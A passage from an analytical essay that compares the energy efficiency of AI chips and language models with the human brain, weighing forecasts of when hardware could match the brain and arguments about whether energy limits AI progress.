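As t grows, (1 − r)^t approaches zero and the total number of doublings approaches a limit. That limit is 9.7 doublings, a gain of about 860-fold, if r is 5%, and 4.7 doublings, or 27-fold, if r is 10%. The table applies this to Rubin's 16-bit peak, without any separate ceiling.

| Brain compute estimate | Steady rate | Rate shrinks 5% a year | Rate shrinks 10% a year |
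|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP/s | 2029 | 2029 | 2030 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 2036 | 2039 | 2055 |
| 10^16 FLOP/s | 2043 | 2058 | never |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 2049 | never | never |

The slowdown has almost no effect on dates in the next few years, because it has little time to build up, but it greatly delays later dates and turns the latest into "never". In the simulation, a slowdown like this would do the same to many of the draws from the 2040s and 2050s. A forecast's median may therefore look stable even when its upper tail is very uncertain.

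A 5% yearly slowdown is somewhat steeper than the one after Dennard scaling ended. Between 2000 and 2015, the doubling time lengthened from about 1.5 to about 2.5 years, which means the rate of improvement shrank by 3.4% a year. But progress has also recovered at times. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) tracks the most efficient supercomputers, which went from 4.5 × 10^9 FLOP/J in late 2013 to 6.5 × 10^10 in 2023, doubling about every 2.6 years. Their efficiency fell behind Koomey's law early in the period, rose faster after 2019 as GPU-based machines moved up the rankings, and did not improve significantly in the last lists studied. A curve fitted to any three or four of those years would have given the wrong long-run rate.

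### Recent projections

Olin-Ammentorp's *More than MACs* takes the most direct approach, comparing the energy of a digital multiplication with that of a synaptic operation. Its data come from the Lincoln AI Computing Survey, which lists 170 AI accelerators. Most fall short of even the low estimate for the brain, 3.5 × 10^12 operations per joule, but some chips that use 4-bit or 8-bit integers approach or exceed it. Extending the trend, Olin-Ammentorp projects that a multiplication could use no more energy than a synaptic operation "over the next decade", which means by about 2035.

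This seems, if anything, cautious for low-precision arithmetic. At 8 bits, Rubin is already 2.8 times as efficient as the low brain estimate and needs a 3.6-fold improvement to match the high one, 3.5 × 10^13. That would take until about 2031 if efficiency doubles every two years, or 2032 if it doubles every three. At 16 bits, the dates are about 2035 and 2039. However, the comparison favours chips because it uses their peak speeds but the brain's average activity. Olin-Ammentorp also does not treat the projected match as the end of the brain's advantage, arguing that memory and learning matter more.

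Sharma gives three scenarios for sustained efficiency in 2035: 10^13, 10^14 and 10^15 FLOP/J. Starting from 10^12 FLOP/J in 2026, these require efficiency to double every 2.7, 1.4 and 0.9 years, respectively. Only the first is in line with the measured trends for a fixed precision. It falls short of the middle brain target in 2035 but would reach it in about 2041 if the trend continued.

The two faster scenarios are better understood as requirements than as forecasts, because Sharma starts by assuming how fast the computing used to train the largest AI models will grow, then divides that growth between more energy and better efficiency. The division is inconsistent. For the slowest scenario, Sharma attributes a tenfold gain to efficiency in one part of the paper but says in another that about a hundredfold gain is needed. With the larger gain, that scenario would reach the brain target before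 2035 under the same assumptions about training.

Newer GPUs let us check the efficiency doubling times that Krauss and Sandberg assumed, which were 3 years and 1.57 years respectively. Sandberg's example of a good GPU, the Titan X, performed 2.5 × 10^10 FLOP/J. At its 16-bit peak, Rubin is 90 times as efficient, which means a doubling about every 1.7 years since 2016, close to Sandberg's assumption. But the Titan X figure is for 32-bit arithmetic on ordinary cores. NVIDIA lists Rubin at 130 teraFLOP/s for 32-bit numbers, or 7.2 × 10^10 FLOP/J at 1,800 watts, which is only 2.9 times the Titan X's efficiency. At that precision, efficiency has doubled about every seven years, much more slowly than even Krauss assumed. Sandberg's rate has roughly held only for users who could switch to lower-precision numbers and Tensor Cores.

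### How the older price forecasts fared

Moravec forecast in 1998 that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS (10^14 instructions per second) before 2030. He based this figure, his estimate of what matching the brain requires, on the retina. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement, and the retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, which is equivalent to 10^9 instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which brings the total to 10^14.

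As a check, Moravec pointed to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialized chips were equivalent to about 3 million MIPS for chess, or one-thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess.

Moravec's price forecast looks close to right. Colossus, xAI's data centre, cost $35,000 in hardware for each 10^15 FLOP/s in March 2025, or $3,500 for each 10^14. That is 3.5 times Moravec's $1,000, a gap of 1.8 doublings. In Epoch AI's data, the computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years for AI GPUs and every 2.5 years for GPUs in general. Either rate would bring the price down to $1,000 in 2029. The date may be earlier, because a home computer doesn't need a data centre's networking. This comparison counts a 16-bit FLOP as one of Moravec's instructions, which favours the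 forecast because most computers of the time worked with longer numbers.

The trend behind the forecast was less steady than the result suggests. In the late 1990s, computer performance was doubling every 12 months, and Moravec's chart suggested that progress might speed up further, but it slowed down. Moravec estimated that 1 MIPS cost $1,000 in 1990. At Colossus's prices, $1,000 buys about 29 million times as much computing power, which means it doubled every 1.4 years on average.

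In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) describes how the forecast changed over three decades. In the early 1970s, Moravec compared switching in the brain and in computer circuits, and estimated that the brain performs about 10^12 operations per second. A project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme might build a machine that fast in ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s it was clear that no such project was coming, and the forecast changed to a supercomputer in about 20 years.

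In the mid-1980s, Moravec scaled up from the retina by neuron count and got 10^13 operations per second, which a $10,000 computer would reach by 2020 or 2030. The later estimate of 10^14 came from scaling by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

Between the last two versions, the brain estimate rose tenfold and the price target fell tenfold. Together these changes made the goal 100 times harder, or 6.6 doublings further away. The date still stayed at about 2030, because new data showed that the cost of computing was falling faster than before. The date's stability was not evidence that the inputs were right, because two large revisions had cancelled out.

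In 2017, AI Impacts set an easier price target by asking when hardware that matches the brain would cost no more than a human worker, at roughly $100 an hour. At that rate, running a machine day and night for three years costs $2.6 million. Dividing AI Impacts' brain estimate of 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s by $2.6 million gives a target of 0.4 to 13 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar.

The rest of the calculation has the same form as the one for energy. AI Impacts put the hardware of 2017 at 0.3 to 30 × 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar, improving by 16 to 78% a year. Combining the extremes gave a wait of −14 to 41 years, where a negative number means that hardware had already passed the target. Both ends use the slow growth rate, because slower growth makes past dates earlier and future dates later. Drawing the inputs from distributions gave −14 to 22 years, or −31 to 99 with a much wider range of brain estimates.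 AI Impacts settled on a 30% chance that such hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would arrive later.

By early 2025, Colossus provided 2.9 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar, seven times the low end of the target and slightly above its geometric midpoint of 2.3 × 10^10. At Epoch AI's growth rates of 32 to 39% a year, hardware would pass the high end in about 2030. These rates are well inside the range that AI Impacts assumed.

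The hardware side of the forecast has held up, and eight years of price data have settled much of the uncertainty about chips. But nobody can yet say which of the three outcomes was correct, because those data don't show how much computation the brain needs. If it needs 10^15 FLOP/s, the target was 3.8 × 10^8 FLOP/s per dollar, and cheap hardware had probably passed it before AI Impacts made the forecast. If it needs 10^18, the target is 3.8 × 10^11, which is still 13 times what Colossus provided.

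## Comparing energy per task instead of per operation

FLOP per joule measures how cheaply hardware does arithmetic, but people usually want a finished piece of work, such as an answer or a report. The energy this takes is

joules per task = operations per task ÷ operations per joule

A chip can therefore make up for using more energy per operation by doing each task in fewer operations. Sandberg notes that imitating the brain's operations makes sense only if engineers can't find another route to AI or want to copy a particular brain.

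Language models seem to need far fewer operations per word than the brain. They process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and perform about two FLOP per token for each parameter (stored weight) they use. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) assumes that GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, uses 100 billion parameters at a time. It would therefore perform 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 4 × 10^11 per word at two tokens per word. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s and speaks 200 words a minute performs 3 × 10^14 FLOP in the time it takes to say one word, 750 times as many as the model. Such a brain is 35 times as energy-efficient per operation as an H100, but it would still use 21 times as much energy per word as an H100 running at its peak.

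### Energy per word

In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp makes this comparison with measured energy. People converse at a median of about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses

20 W × 60 s ÷ 200 words = 6 joules per word

Most people speak between 100 and 300 words a minute, which gives 12 to 4 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp took the energy per token of 12 language models from ML.ENERGY, a public benchmark run on H100 and B200 GPUs, and doubled it because a word averages about two tokens. The models used less energy per word than people. A U-test, which ranks the values from both groups together and calculates how often chance would separate them at least as clearly, gave a probability below 0.001.

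That probability is weak evidence because the human values come from an assumed normal distribution of speaking rates at a fixed 20 watts. The test accounts for differences in speaking rate, but not for the possibility that speaking a word and generating one take different amounts of work.

*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports newer measurements from the same benchmark. Qwen 3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, used 0.151 joules per token in ordinary chat on a B200. At two tokens per word, that is about 0.3 joules per word, a twentieth of the brain's 6. Across all the models tested, the average chat response used 184 joules for 717 tokens, or about 0.5 joules per word.

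These figures cover only the GPU. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o includes the rest of the data centre and assumes the chips reach only 10% of their peak speed. The estimate is about 1,050 joules for a 500-token answer. OpenAI's tokens average 0.75 words, so this is about 2.8 joules per word, still less than half the brain's figure.

### Batching

The models' low energy use depends on batching, in which a GPU generates the next token for many users at once. To produce a token, the GPU must read the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve everyone in the batch. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token with a simple formula:

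E(b) ≈ (mb + k) ÷ b = m + k/b

The energy per token is k/b + m, where b is the number of users in the batch, k is the energy needed to load the weights once, and m is the energy that each user's own calculations add. As b grows, k/b shrinks towards zero and the energy per token approaches m. Once the batch is very large, adding more users saves little more energy per token and makes every user wait longer.

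Two of Chung and colleagues' measurements are enough for a rough estimate of both constants. Qwen 3 32B used 0.209 joules per token with 128 users and 0.151 with 512, so

k × (1/128 − 1/512) = 0.058

which gives k ≈ 9.9 joules and m ≈ 0.13 joules. The table extends the formula to smaller batches.

| Users in the batch | Joules per token | Joules per word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 20 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
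| 16 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 128 (measured) | 0.209 | 0.42 |
| 512 (measured) | 0.151 | 0.30 |

By this estimate, the model uses over three times as much energy per word as a brain when it serves one user, and slightly less than a brain when it serves four. The figure for one user is physically plausible. The model's weights fill 64 gigabytes at 16 bits, and an H100 takes 19 milliseconds and up to 13 joules to read them.

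Direct measurements are consistent with this. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) ran four larger models on eight H100s with one request at a time. The models used 9.8 to 33 joules per token, or 20 to 66 joules per word. On average, this was 6.6 times the energy they used with full batches, because token generation speed fell 11-fold while power draw fell only 1.5-fold.

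Batching also saves less energy when prompts are long, since the GPU has to process each user's prompt separately. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured a small model writing ten-token answers. Serving 16 users together cut the energy per token 6.3-fold when the prompts were 512 tokens long, but only 1.17-fold when they were about 4,000 tokens long.

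The appropriate batch size depends on the purpose of the comparison. Data centres serve many people at once, so the batched figure is right for estimating how much energy society uses to get a page of text. A brain handles one stream of experience and can't spread its energy use across many users. The same would be true of a robot or a personal machine, so the single-user figure is a better guide for those.

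### Speech, writing and hidden reasoning

While a person talks, the brain is also seeing, listening and keeping the body upright. Olin-Ammentorp counts all 20 watts, arguing that these processes are not optional. One could instead count only the energy that talking adds. The brain uses about 5% more power during a task, which is about one watt, or 0.3 joules per word. That happens to equal the figure for Qwen 3 32B at its largest batch size.

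Conversation is also among the fastest ways people produce language. Someone who writes 500 considered words in an hour uses 144 joules of brain energy per word. Comparing a model's essay with human small talk therefore understates the energy a person needs for the same task, and the reverse comparison overstates it.

A reasoning model generates a long hidden text before it answers, and the GPU uses energy on every token of it. Chung and colleagues tested Qwen 3 32B with reasoning on graduate-level science questions. It produced 7,035 tokens per response, compared with 627 in chat. The longer texts took up more memory, which limited the batch to 128 users and doubled the energy per token. As a result, a response took 2,192 joules, compared with 95 in chat.

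Reasoning uses extra energy but doesn't always produce a better answer. In 44 comparisons by Yang and Armour, turning reasoning on multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the test score by a median of 4.5 points out of 100, but eight models scored lower. Some of those eight ran out of their token allowance before finishing.

Dividing energy by the number of correct answers avoids having to decide how to value each word. Yang and Armour did this for AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Among models that solved at least 80% of the problems, a correct answer took between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours of GPU energy (a watt-hour is 3,600 joules). Human competitors get three hours for 15 problems, and a brain uses 60 watt-hours in that time. A student who solves all 15 therefore uses 4 watt-hours per correct answer, and an ordinary competitor who solves five uses 12. The most efficient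 models use less energy per correct answer than a student with a perfect score, and the least efficient use about four times as much as a student who solves five.

### Longer tasks

An AI agent works through a job in many steps, running programs and rereading its earlier work, so its energy use grows much faster than the length of its final output. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published energy estimates and adjusts them to cover the server and the building around it. Its reference values are 0.34 watt-hours for a short chat answer, 4.7 for a reasoning answer and 150 for a task delegated to a coding agent. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka et al.), which is included in that database, puts the median query at 0.31 watt-hours and long reasoning or agent queries at more than ten times as much.

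The value for coding agents, which ranges from 60 to 290 watt-hours, is weak evidence because it comes from one analyst's own usage logs and an assumed energy per token. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) measured its agents' energy use directly on GDPval, a set of 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing accounts or planning a factory schedule. The model GLM 5.2 used 119 watt-hours (0.430 megajoules) per task, and the smaller Gemma 4 31B used 27 watt-hours.

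The table converts these figures into the time a person could work on the same energy. If a person needs longer than that to do the task, the machine uses less energy.

| Work | Energy | Time for a brain at 20 W | Time for a body at 100 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat response, Qwen 3 32B | 95 J | 5 seconds | 1 second |
| Science question with reasoning, Qwen 3 32B | 2,192 J | 110 seconds | 22 seconds |
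| Short chat answer (Bahi) | 0.34 Wh | 61 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Reasoning answer (Bahi) | 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Professional task, Gemma 4 31B | 27 Wh | 1.3 hours | 16 minutes |
| Professional task, GLM 5.2 | 119 Wh | 6 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Delegated coding task (Bahi) | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |

For the professional tasks, Zeinali and colleagues also recorded how long human experts took. They credited an agent with saving an expert's time only if its work matched or beat the expert's, but counted the energy of every attempt. GLM 5.2 saved 1.64 hours per task. A brain uses 33 watt-hours in that time, and the agent used 3.6 times as much. Gemma 4 31B saved about 1.04 hours, in which a brain uses 21 watt-hours, and the agent used 1.3 times as much. Both ratios slightly overstate the agents' energy use relative to the brain's, because the time saved excludes the minutes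 the agent took.

Other features of the study favour the machines. An AI model judged the work, and it agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 sampled comparisons. The estimate of time saved excludes any time a person would spend checking the result. Compared with experts who used AI themselves, GLM 5.2 saved 65% less time per joule. That would raise its ratio from 3.6 to about 10, before counting the energy used by the experts' own AI.

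### Brain or body, chip or data centre

Neither agent uses less energy per task than a human brain at 20 watts, but both use less than a whole body at 100 watts. Zeinali and colleagues measured the energy used by the GPUs, processors and memory. Including networking, cooling and power conversion would multiply the total by about 1.6, based on Epoch AI's factors for a leading data centre. The table gives the results in watt-hours per task.

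| | GLM 5.2 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, metered parts | 119 | 27 |
| Agent, with the rest of the data centre | 190 | 43 |
| Expert's brain for the time saved | 33 | 21 |
| Expert's body for the time saved | 164 | 104 |

Comparing the metered parts with the brain, or the whole data centre with the whole body, puts the model and the human on similar terms. GLM 5.2 uses more energy in both comparisons, though only about 16% more than the body. Gemma 4 31B uses slightly more energy than the brain but less than half as much as the body.

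The choice of what to count also matters for chat. Google's median text prompt takes 0.24 watt-hours counting the whole system but 0.10 counting only the active chips, according to figures Bahi cites. People's work also uses energy outside the body. A laptop in active use draws about 30 watts, more than a human brain, so over four hours an expert's laptop alone uses as much electricity as GLM 5.2 does on a task.

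Arguably, the comparison should leave out the body entirely. A person's body still uses 100 watts after they hand a task to an agent, so the agent's electricity adds to the world's energy use. The whole-body figure makes sense for comparing two ways of supporting a worker's output, but not for predicting how much energy automation would save.

### Raising a person and training a model

In February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that such comparisons often count the energy used to train AI but not the energy used to train people. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said at a summit in India (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). He mentioned 20 years of life and food, and the evolution of the hundred billion people who came before. According to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman would like remind you that humans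 use a lot*, Altman thought AI had probably already caught up with people on energy efficiency per question, if the energy used for training is left out.

The upbringing is easy to estimate:

100 W × 20 years ≈ 17.5 megawatt-hours

This figure is somewhat too high for a child's smaller body, and it leaves out the energy used by homes, schools and transport. Olin-Ammentorp uses 25 years, or 22 megawatt-hours, and finds that this is about the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion parameters.

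Epoch AI estimates that training a model comparable to GPT-4o took 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months, or roughly 49 gigawatt-hours. That is about as much energy as 2,800 human bodies use in their first 20 years. But a company can copy a trained model's weights to as many machines as it likes, whereas every child has to learn to read from the beginning. ChatGPT had 300 million users, so each user's share of the training energy was about 160 watt-hours, which a human body uses in about an hour and forty minutes.

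The result is less favorable when the same energy is spread over messages. At a billion messages a day for the nine months GPT-4o had then been available, training adds 0.18 watt-hours to each message, on top of the 0.3 watt-hours used to answer it. That 0.18 covers only the final training run. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of the computing that three developers, including OpenAI, used for research and development. The rest went to experiments, failed attempts and models they never released. Ostrovsky estimates that a reply from a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of development.

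We can spread the energy used in a person's upbringing over their working hours in the same way. For a career of 40 years at 2,000 hours a year, 17.5 megawatt-hours comes to about 220 watt-hours for each hour worked, more than twice what the body uses in that hour. This accounting makes human work look very energy-intensive, but it treats childhood only as preparation for work.

Altman's point about evolution doesn't favour either people or language models. The models learn from text that people wrote, so if the energy used in human evolution counts toward a person's energy total, it counts toward a model's as well.

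The brain's 20 watts also cover the energy it uses to learn while it works. The energy used to run a model usually doesn't include learning, because the model's weights normally stay fixed after training. A developer who wants the model to retain new skills has to train it further, which uses more energy.

### How well FLOP per joule predicts energy per task

If energy per task fell in proportion to gains in FLOP/J, the objection to counting operations would affect a forecast's starting point but not its slope. The two measures agree fairly well when one GPU replaces another. The B200 performs about 60% more 16-bit operations per joule than the H100 at peak, which should cut energy per token by 37%. Chung and colleagues compared the two chips at equal response speeds and found a median cut of 35%, although individual results ranged from an 82% cut to a 53% increase.

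Lowering numerical precision saves less energy per task than the gain in peak FLOP/J implies. Going from 16 to 8 bits doubles the H100's peak FLOP/J, which should halve the energy, but Yang and Armour measured a saving of only 21% on that chip and 27% across their three main systems. With small batches, Chung and colleagues found that 8-bit models often used more energy than 16-bit ones, because converting the numbers takes extra work and the faster arithmetic units sit idle. Estimates of when hardware could match the brain therefore overstate the efficiency language models have gained so far if they rely on low-precision peak figures.

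Software can reduce energy per task much faster than hardware does. Google reports that the energy of its median text prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, according to Bahi. If FLOP/J doubles every two years, chips account for a factor of only 1.4, and the remaining factor of 23 came from other changes, such as better models and fuller use of the machines. Google's figure covers only one company's service, and Yang and Armour found no clear trend in energy per point of test score between older and newer open models, since the newer ones scored higher but many also used more energy.

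### The memory gap

A brain stores far more than a chip can. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain holds 59 to 590 terabytes, counting 4.7 bits per synapse. Among the 170 AI accelerators in the survey used for *More than MACs*, the one with the most memory holds 288 gigabytes, 200 to 2,000 times less.

FLOP/J doesn't account for memory capacity. A B200 has 180 gigabytes of memory, so holding even the low estimate of 59 terabytes would take 328 of them, drawing 328 kilowatts. At 8 bits, those chips could perform 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, enough for 1,500 brains at the middle estimate, but they could store the contents of only one. Improving their FLOP/J tenfold wouldn't reduce the number of chips needed, because it wouldn't add memory.

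Slower kinds of memory hold more data but take more time and energy to use. Yang and Armour ran two models that were too big for one chip's fast memory by keeping 57% and 91% of the weights in the slower memory next to it. The models ran at 4 to 22% of the speed expected for their size and used 1.8 to 7.2 times as much energy per token. Memory bandwidth per watt has also improved more slowly than FLOP/J, so more efficient arithmetic alone won't eliminate this penalty.

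Memory capacity affects energy use even when the model fits, because the memory left after loading the weights limits the batch size. Chung and colleagues ran GPT-OSS 120B on one H100, which had room to serve only 64 users at a time. Two H100s could serve 2,048, and the model's lowest energy per token fell by 68%, although the chips' FLOP/J did not change.

But a machine may not need 59 terabytes to do a brain's work. The estimate assumes that every synapse holds useful information, and nobody knows how much of that information is redundant. The largest models Yang and Armour tested fit in about 0.4 terabytes, less than 1% of the low estimate, and GLM 5.2 does professional work on eight GPUs. The memory gap is a serious obstacle to copying a brain synapse by synapse, but it is much less clear that it is an obstacle to matching the brain's abilities.

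## What a parity date says about AI progress

A parity date can help estimate what AI will cost to run and how many systems the world can power at once. It is a poor guide to when AI will reach a given level of ability, because AI already does many expert tasks on chips whose energy efficiency is well below the middle brain target. Some writers still see energy efficiency as a main constraint on human-level AI or a barrier to more capable AI.

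### Cannell's argument

Jacob Cannell argues that natural selection favoured brains that did more with the same energy, much as competition favours AI developers who get more computing for the same money. He also argues that the capability of a brain or an AI system depends largely on how much computation goes into its learning. In 2022 he estimated that a human brain performs about 10^25 operations while it learns. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took 3 × 10^23 operations to train. By extending the growth in the size of training runs, Cannell estimated a 75% chance of human-level AI by 2032.

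That forecast counts operations, so energy affects it only through the cost of computing. Energy matters more to Cannell's view of what happens after hardware matches the brain. Cannell believes the brain is already close to the practical physical limits of efficiency. If so, hardware that matches it will have little room left to improve, and progress beyond human-level AI will be slower. Human-level AI would also arrive only near the end of the long improvement in chips. If the brain were instead a million times less efficient than the limits allow, hardware could improve another millionfold after matching it, and AI might speed up that improvement by helping to design chips. The result could be a hard takeoff, a rapid jump from human-level AI to something far more capable.

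How fast this improvement would be depends on the doubling time. Cannell puts a millionfold gain, or 20 doublings, at perhaps two decades of progress, which assumes one doubling a year. Energy efficiency has recently doubled every two to three years, and at that rate the same gain would take 40 to 60 years. The middle CMOS ceiling at 8 bits is only 23 times the middle brain target, so chips would go from the target to the ceiling in 9 to 14 years. In neither case would efficiency alone produce a sudden jump, unless AI greatly speeds up chip design. Better software or more chips could still produce one, and limits on FLOP/J do not prevent either.

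### Stiefel and Coggan's energy barrier

Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan made a much stronger claim in 2023. In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, they argue that a superintelligence, a system well beyond human ability, would need more power than a large industrial country can generate. They calculate its power as

power = E × f × G × s

where E is the power of one brain, f is the number of times less efficient computers are, G is the number of people the system must match together, and s is the factor by which it must surpass them. They use 12 watts for the brain and set G at 8 billion, because people achieve most things in groups. They set s at 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. With f at 2.7 × 10^13, the result is

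12 W × 2.7 × 10^13 × 8 × 10^9 × 3 = 7.8 × 10^24 W

Surpassing just one person would take 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

The value of f comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours. Scaling this to the number of neurons in a human brain gives 2.7 gigawatts for eight hours, or 7.8 × 10^13 joules. A real brain uses 12 joules in that second, so the ratio is 6.5 × 10^12. Stiefel and Coggan get a figure four times higher because they calculate the ratio of 2.7 gigawatts to 12 watts as 9 × 10^8 instead of 2.25 × 10^8.

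The choice of simulation matters far more than this slip. At the computer's rated speed, the scaled-up simulation would perform about 4 × 10^23 FLOP for each second of brain activity. That is 400 million times Carlsmith's middle value, and he gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes as much as 10^21 FLOP/s.

Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine need not copy the brain's biology, and that leaving out detail might save a factor of a thousand. But they say equal intelligence requires an equal amount of computation, and they reject clever programming as a way around this. That premise makes their conclusion nearly true by definition, because a program that did the same work in fewer operations would not count as equally intelligent.

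They also invite readers to try other values. The middle brain estimate and Sharma's sustained efficiency for present hardware give an f of 50. With 20 watts for the brain, surpassing one person threefold then takes 3 kilowatts, and surpassing all 8 billion takes 24 terawatts, about 20 times US capacity. At parity, f is 1 and the power needed to surpass everyone falls to 480 gigawatts, or 40% of US capacity. On these numbers, energy is no barrier to a single very capable system, but it would be a serious one for a system that had to replace everybody's brain at once. A superintelligence probably would not have to, because much of what 8 billion brains do is duplicated. Each one runs its own body and learns the same things as its neighbours.

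### The price of electricity

Steven Byrnes thinks the brain's efficiency has little bearing on when human-level AI arrives. He argued that a machine with a brain-like program could use 10,000 times the brain's power and still cost less in electricity than his local minimum wage. US industrial customers paid an average of 9.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in August 2026, according to EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026), a publication of the US Energy Information Administration. At that price,

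10,000 × 20 W = 200 kW

200 kW × 1 hour × $0.0964 = $19.28

At the average commercial price of 14.47 cents per kilowatt-hour, the hour costs $28.94. That is more than both the federal minimum wage of $7.25 and the $14.25 minimum in Massachusetts, where Byrnes lives, at the time he made the comparison. The claim therefore fails at 10,000 times the brain's power. Byrnes had assumed 12 watts for the brain and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which gives $12. He lowered the multiple to 1,000 after a reader redid the calculation with 20 watts and found that the claim failed. An hour at that level costs $1.93, and the cost reaches the federal minimum wage at about 3,800 times the brain's power. Expert work pays much more than the minimum wage, so a machine that did it could be even less efficient and still break even.

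The chips cost more than the electricity to run them. The hardware in Colossus cost about $23,000 per kilowatt of power. Spread over three years of constant use, that is 89 cents an hour per kilowatt, nine times the price of the electricity.

| Power compared with a brain | Power | Electricity per hour | Hardware per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 1 kW | $0.10 | $0.89 |
| 1,000 times | 20 kW | $1.93 | $18 |
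| 10,000 times | 200 kW | $19.28 | $178 |

The first row uses the middle brain estimate and present hardware. Reaching parity would cut the electricity cost from about 10 cents an hour to 0.2 cents, a saving few employers would notice. In the last row, the hardware alone costs more than the $100 an hour that AI Impacts assumed for a human worker. Byrnes is right that electricity cost would not be the main obstacle, but a machine that inefficient would also need a great many chips.

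Cannell conceded that energy was probably not the tightest constraint on the first human-level agents. He estimated that an agent drawing one kilowatt would cost about $2,000 a year to power and cool, while renting the hardware with power included would cost $5,000 to $20,000 a year. He still held that energy would limit how many such agents could run.

Some published energy costs for AI are too high. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* argues that energy use is already limiting AI, and puts the energy cost of running ChatGPT 3.5 at about $700,000 a day. That would buy 7.3 gigawatt-hours at the industrial electricity price. At Epoch AI's later estimate of 0.3 watt-hours per message, a billion messages would use 0.3 gigawatt-hours, which costs about $29,000.

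### Whether AI needs the brain's operations

Cannell, like Stiefel and Coggan, assumes that a machine as capable as a person must do roughly as much computing as a brain. Sandberg rejects this. In his view, the brain proves only that a system with its efficiency can exist, and a machine could use far less or far more energy for the same mental tasks. Engineers who don't copy the brain can use methods unavailable to it, such as matrix operations that use information from every part of a network, whereas a neuron works only with the signals that reach it. Sandberg also expects chips built for one kind of calculation to save one or two orders of magnitude compared with general-purpose processors.

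Sandberg looked for a minimum energy that thinking requires. In one simple model of spiking neurons, the network loses about one bit of information per spike. A brain with 10^11 neurons that each fire once a second would then lose 10^11 bits per second. Erasing that many bits at the Landauer limit takes roughly 10^-10 watts, about eleven orders of magnitude less than the brain uses. Sandberg calls this a very weak bound, and it could not rule out AI on any realistic power supply.

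Cannell takes the opposite view, arguing that the brain's methods are probably hard to beat because two very different processes, evolution and engineering, have arrived at similar designs. For example, networks that learn from natural images develop features like those in the first stage of the visual cortex.

One objection is that neurons are slow, which limited the methods evolution could try. Each step in the brain takes about 10 milliseconds, and a person recognizes an object in a tenth of a second to a second, so the brain has time for perhaps ten to a hundred steps in sequence. A computer could use an algorithm with thousands of sequential steps, which may need far fewer operations in total. For instance, a programmer who must calculate a sine within two clock cycles has to store a huge table of answers, but a short program can do it in 200 cycles with almost no memory.

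Cannell replies that moving data takes energy, which favours designs that process data in parallel, close to where it is stored. That is a good reason to expect efficient hardware to resemble the brain in some ways, but it does not establish how many operations a given task needs. His best evidence also comes from vision, which brains have been evolving to do well for a very long time.

The brain's efficiency may be more useful as a source of engineering ideas than for forecasting AI progress. In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) look for biological principles that let brains keep learning throughout life while using orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems. Engineers could borrow those principles whether or not AI needs them to match human abilities.

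### The record up to late 2026

Under the middle estimate for the brain, the H100 and B200 are 11 to 36 times less energy-efficient than the brain, depending on the chip and the precision. Models running on such chips can solve most problems in a hard school mathematics competition, and GLM 5.2 saves experts time on professional tasks. If the middle estimate is right, these abilities did not require parity with the brain.

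A lower brain estimate could preserve the link between parity and ability. If 10^14 FLOP/s is enough, Rubin at 8-bit precision has already passed the brain. Nobody can rule this out, but parity would then be in the past, and a date in the 2030s would have no special meaning for AI's abilities.

The evidence counts more strongly against Stiefel and Coggan. GLM 5.2 used 3.6 times as much energy as an expert's brain would have in the time it saved, while their equation assumes a factor of 27 trillion. They exclude successes in limited domains, such as navigating a maze or writing text, and require a machine to match the highest human abilities. Professional tasks from 44 occupations are not a very limited domain, though they do not test everything people can do.

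Cannell's forecast from training computation has done better. Ostrovsky reports that training a recent leading model takes around 10^26 operations, ten times Cannell's figure for a human brain. Cannell expected AI to become roughly as capable as people between 2026 and 2032, and it has moved a long way in that direction. This supports basing forecasts on the number of operations used in training, which a developer can increase by buying more chips and power. It offers little support for basing them on when hardware will use as little energy per operation as the brain.

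### Algorithms and training data

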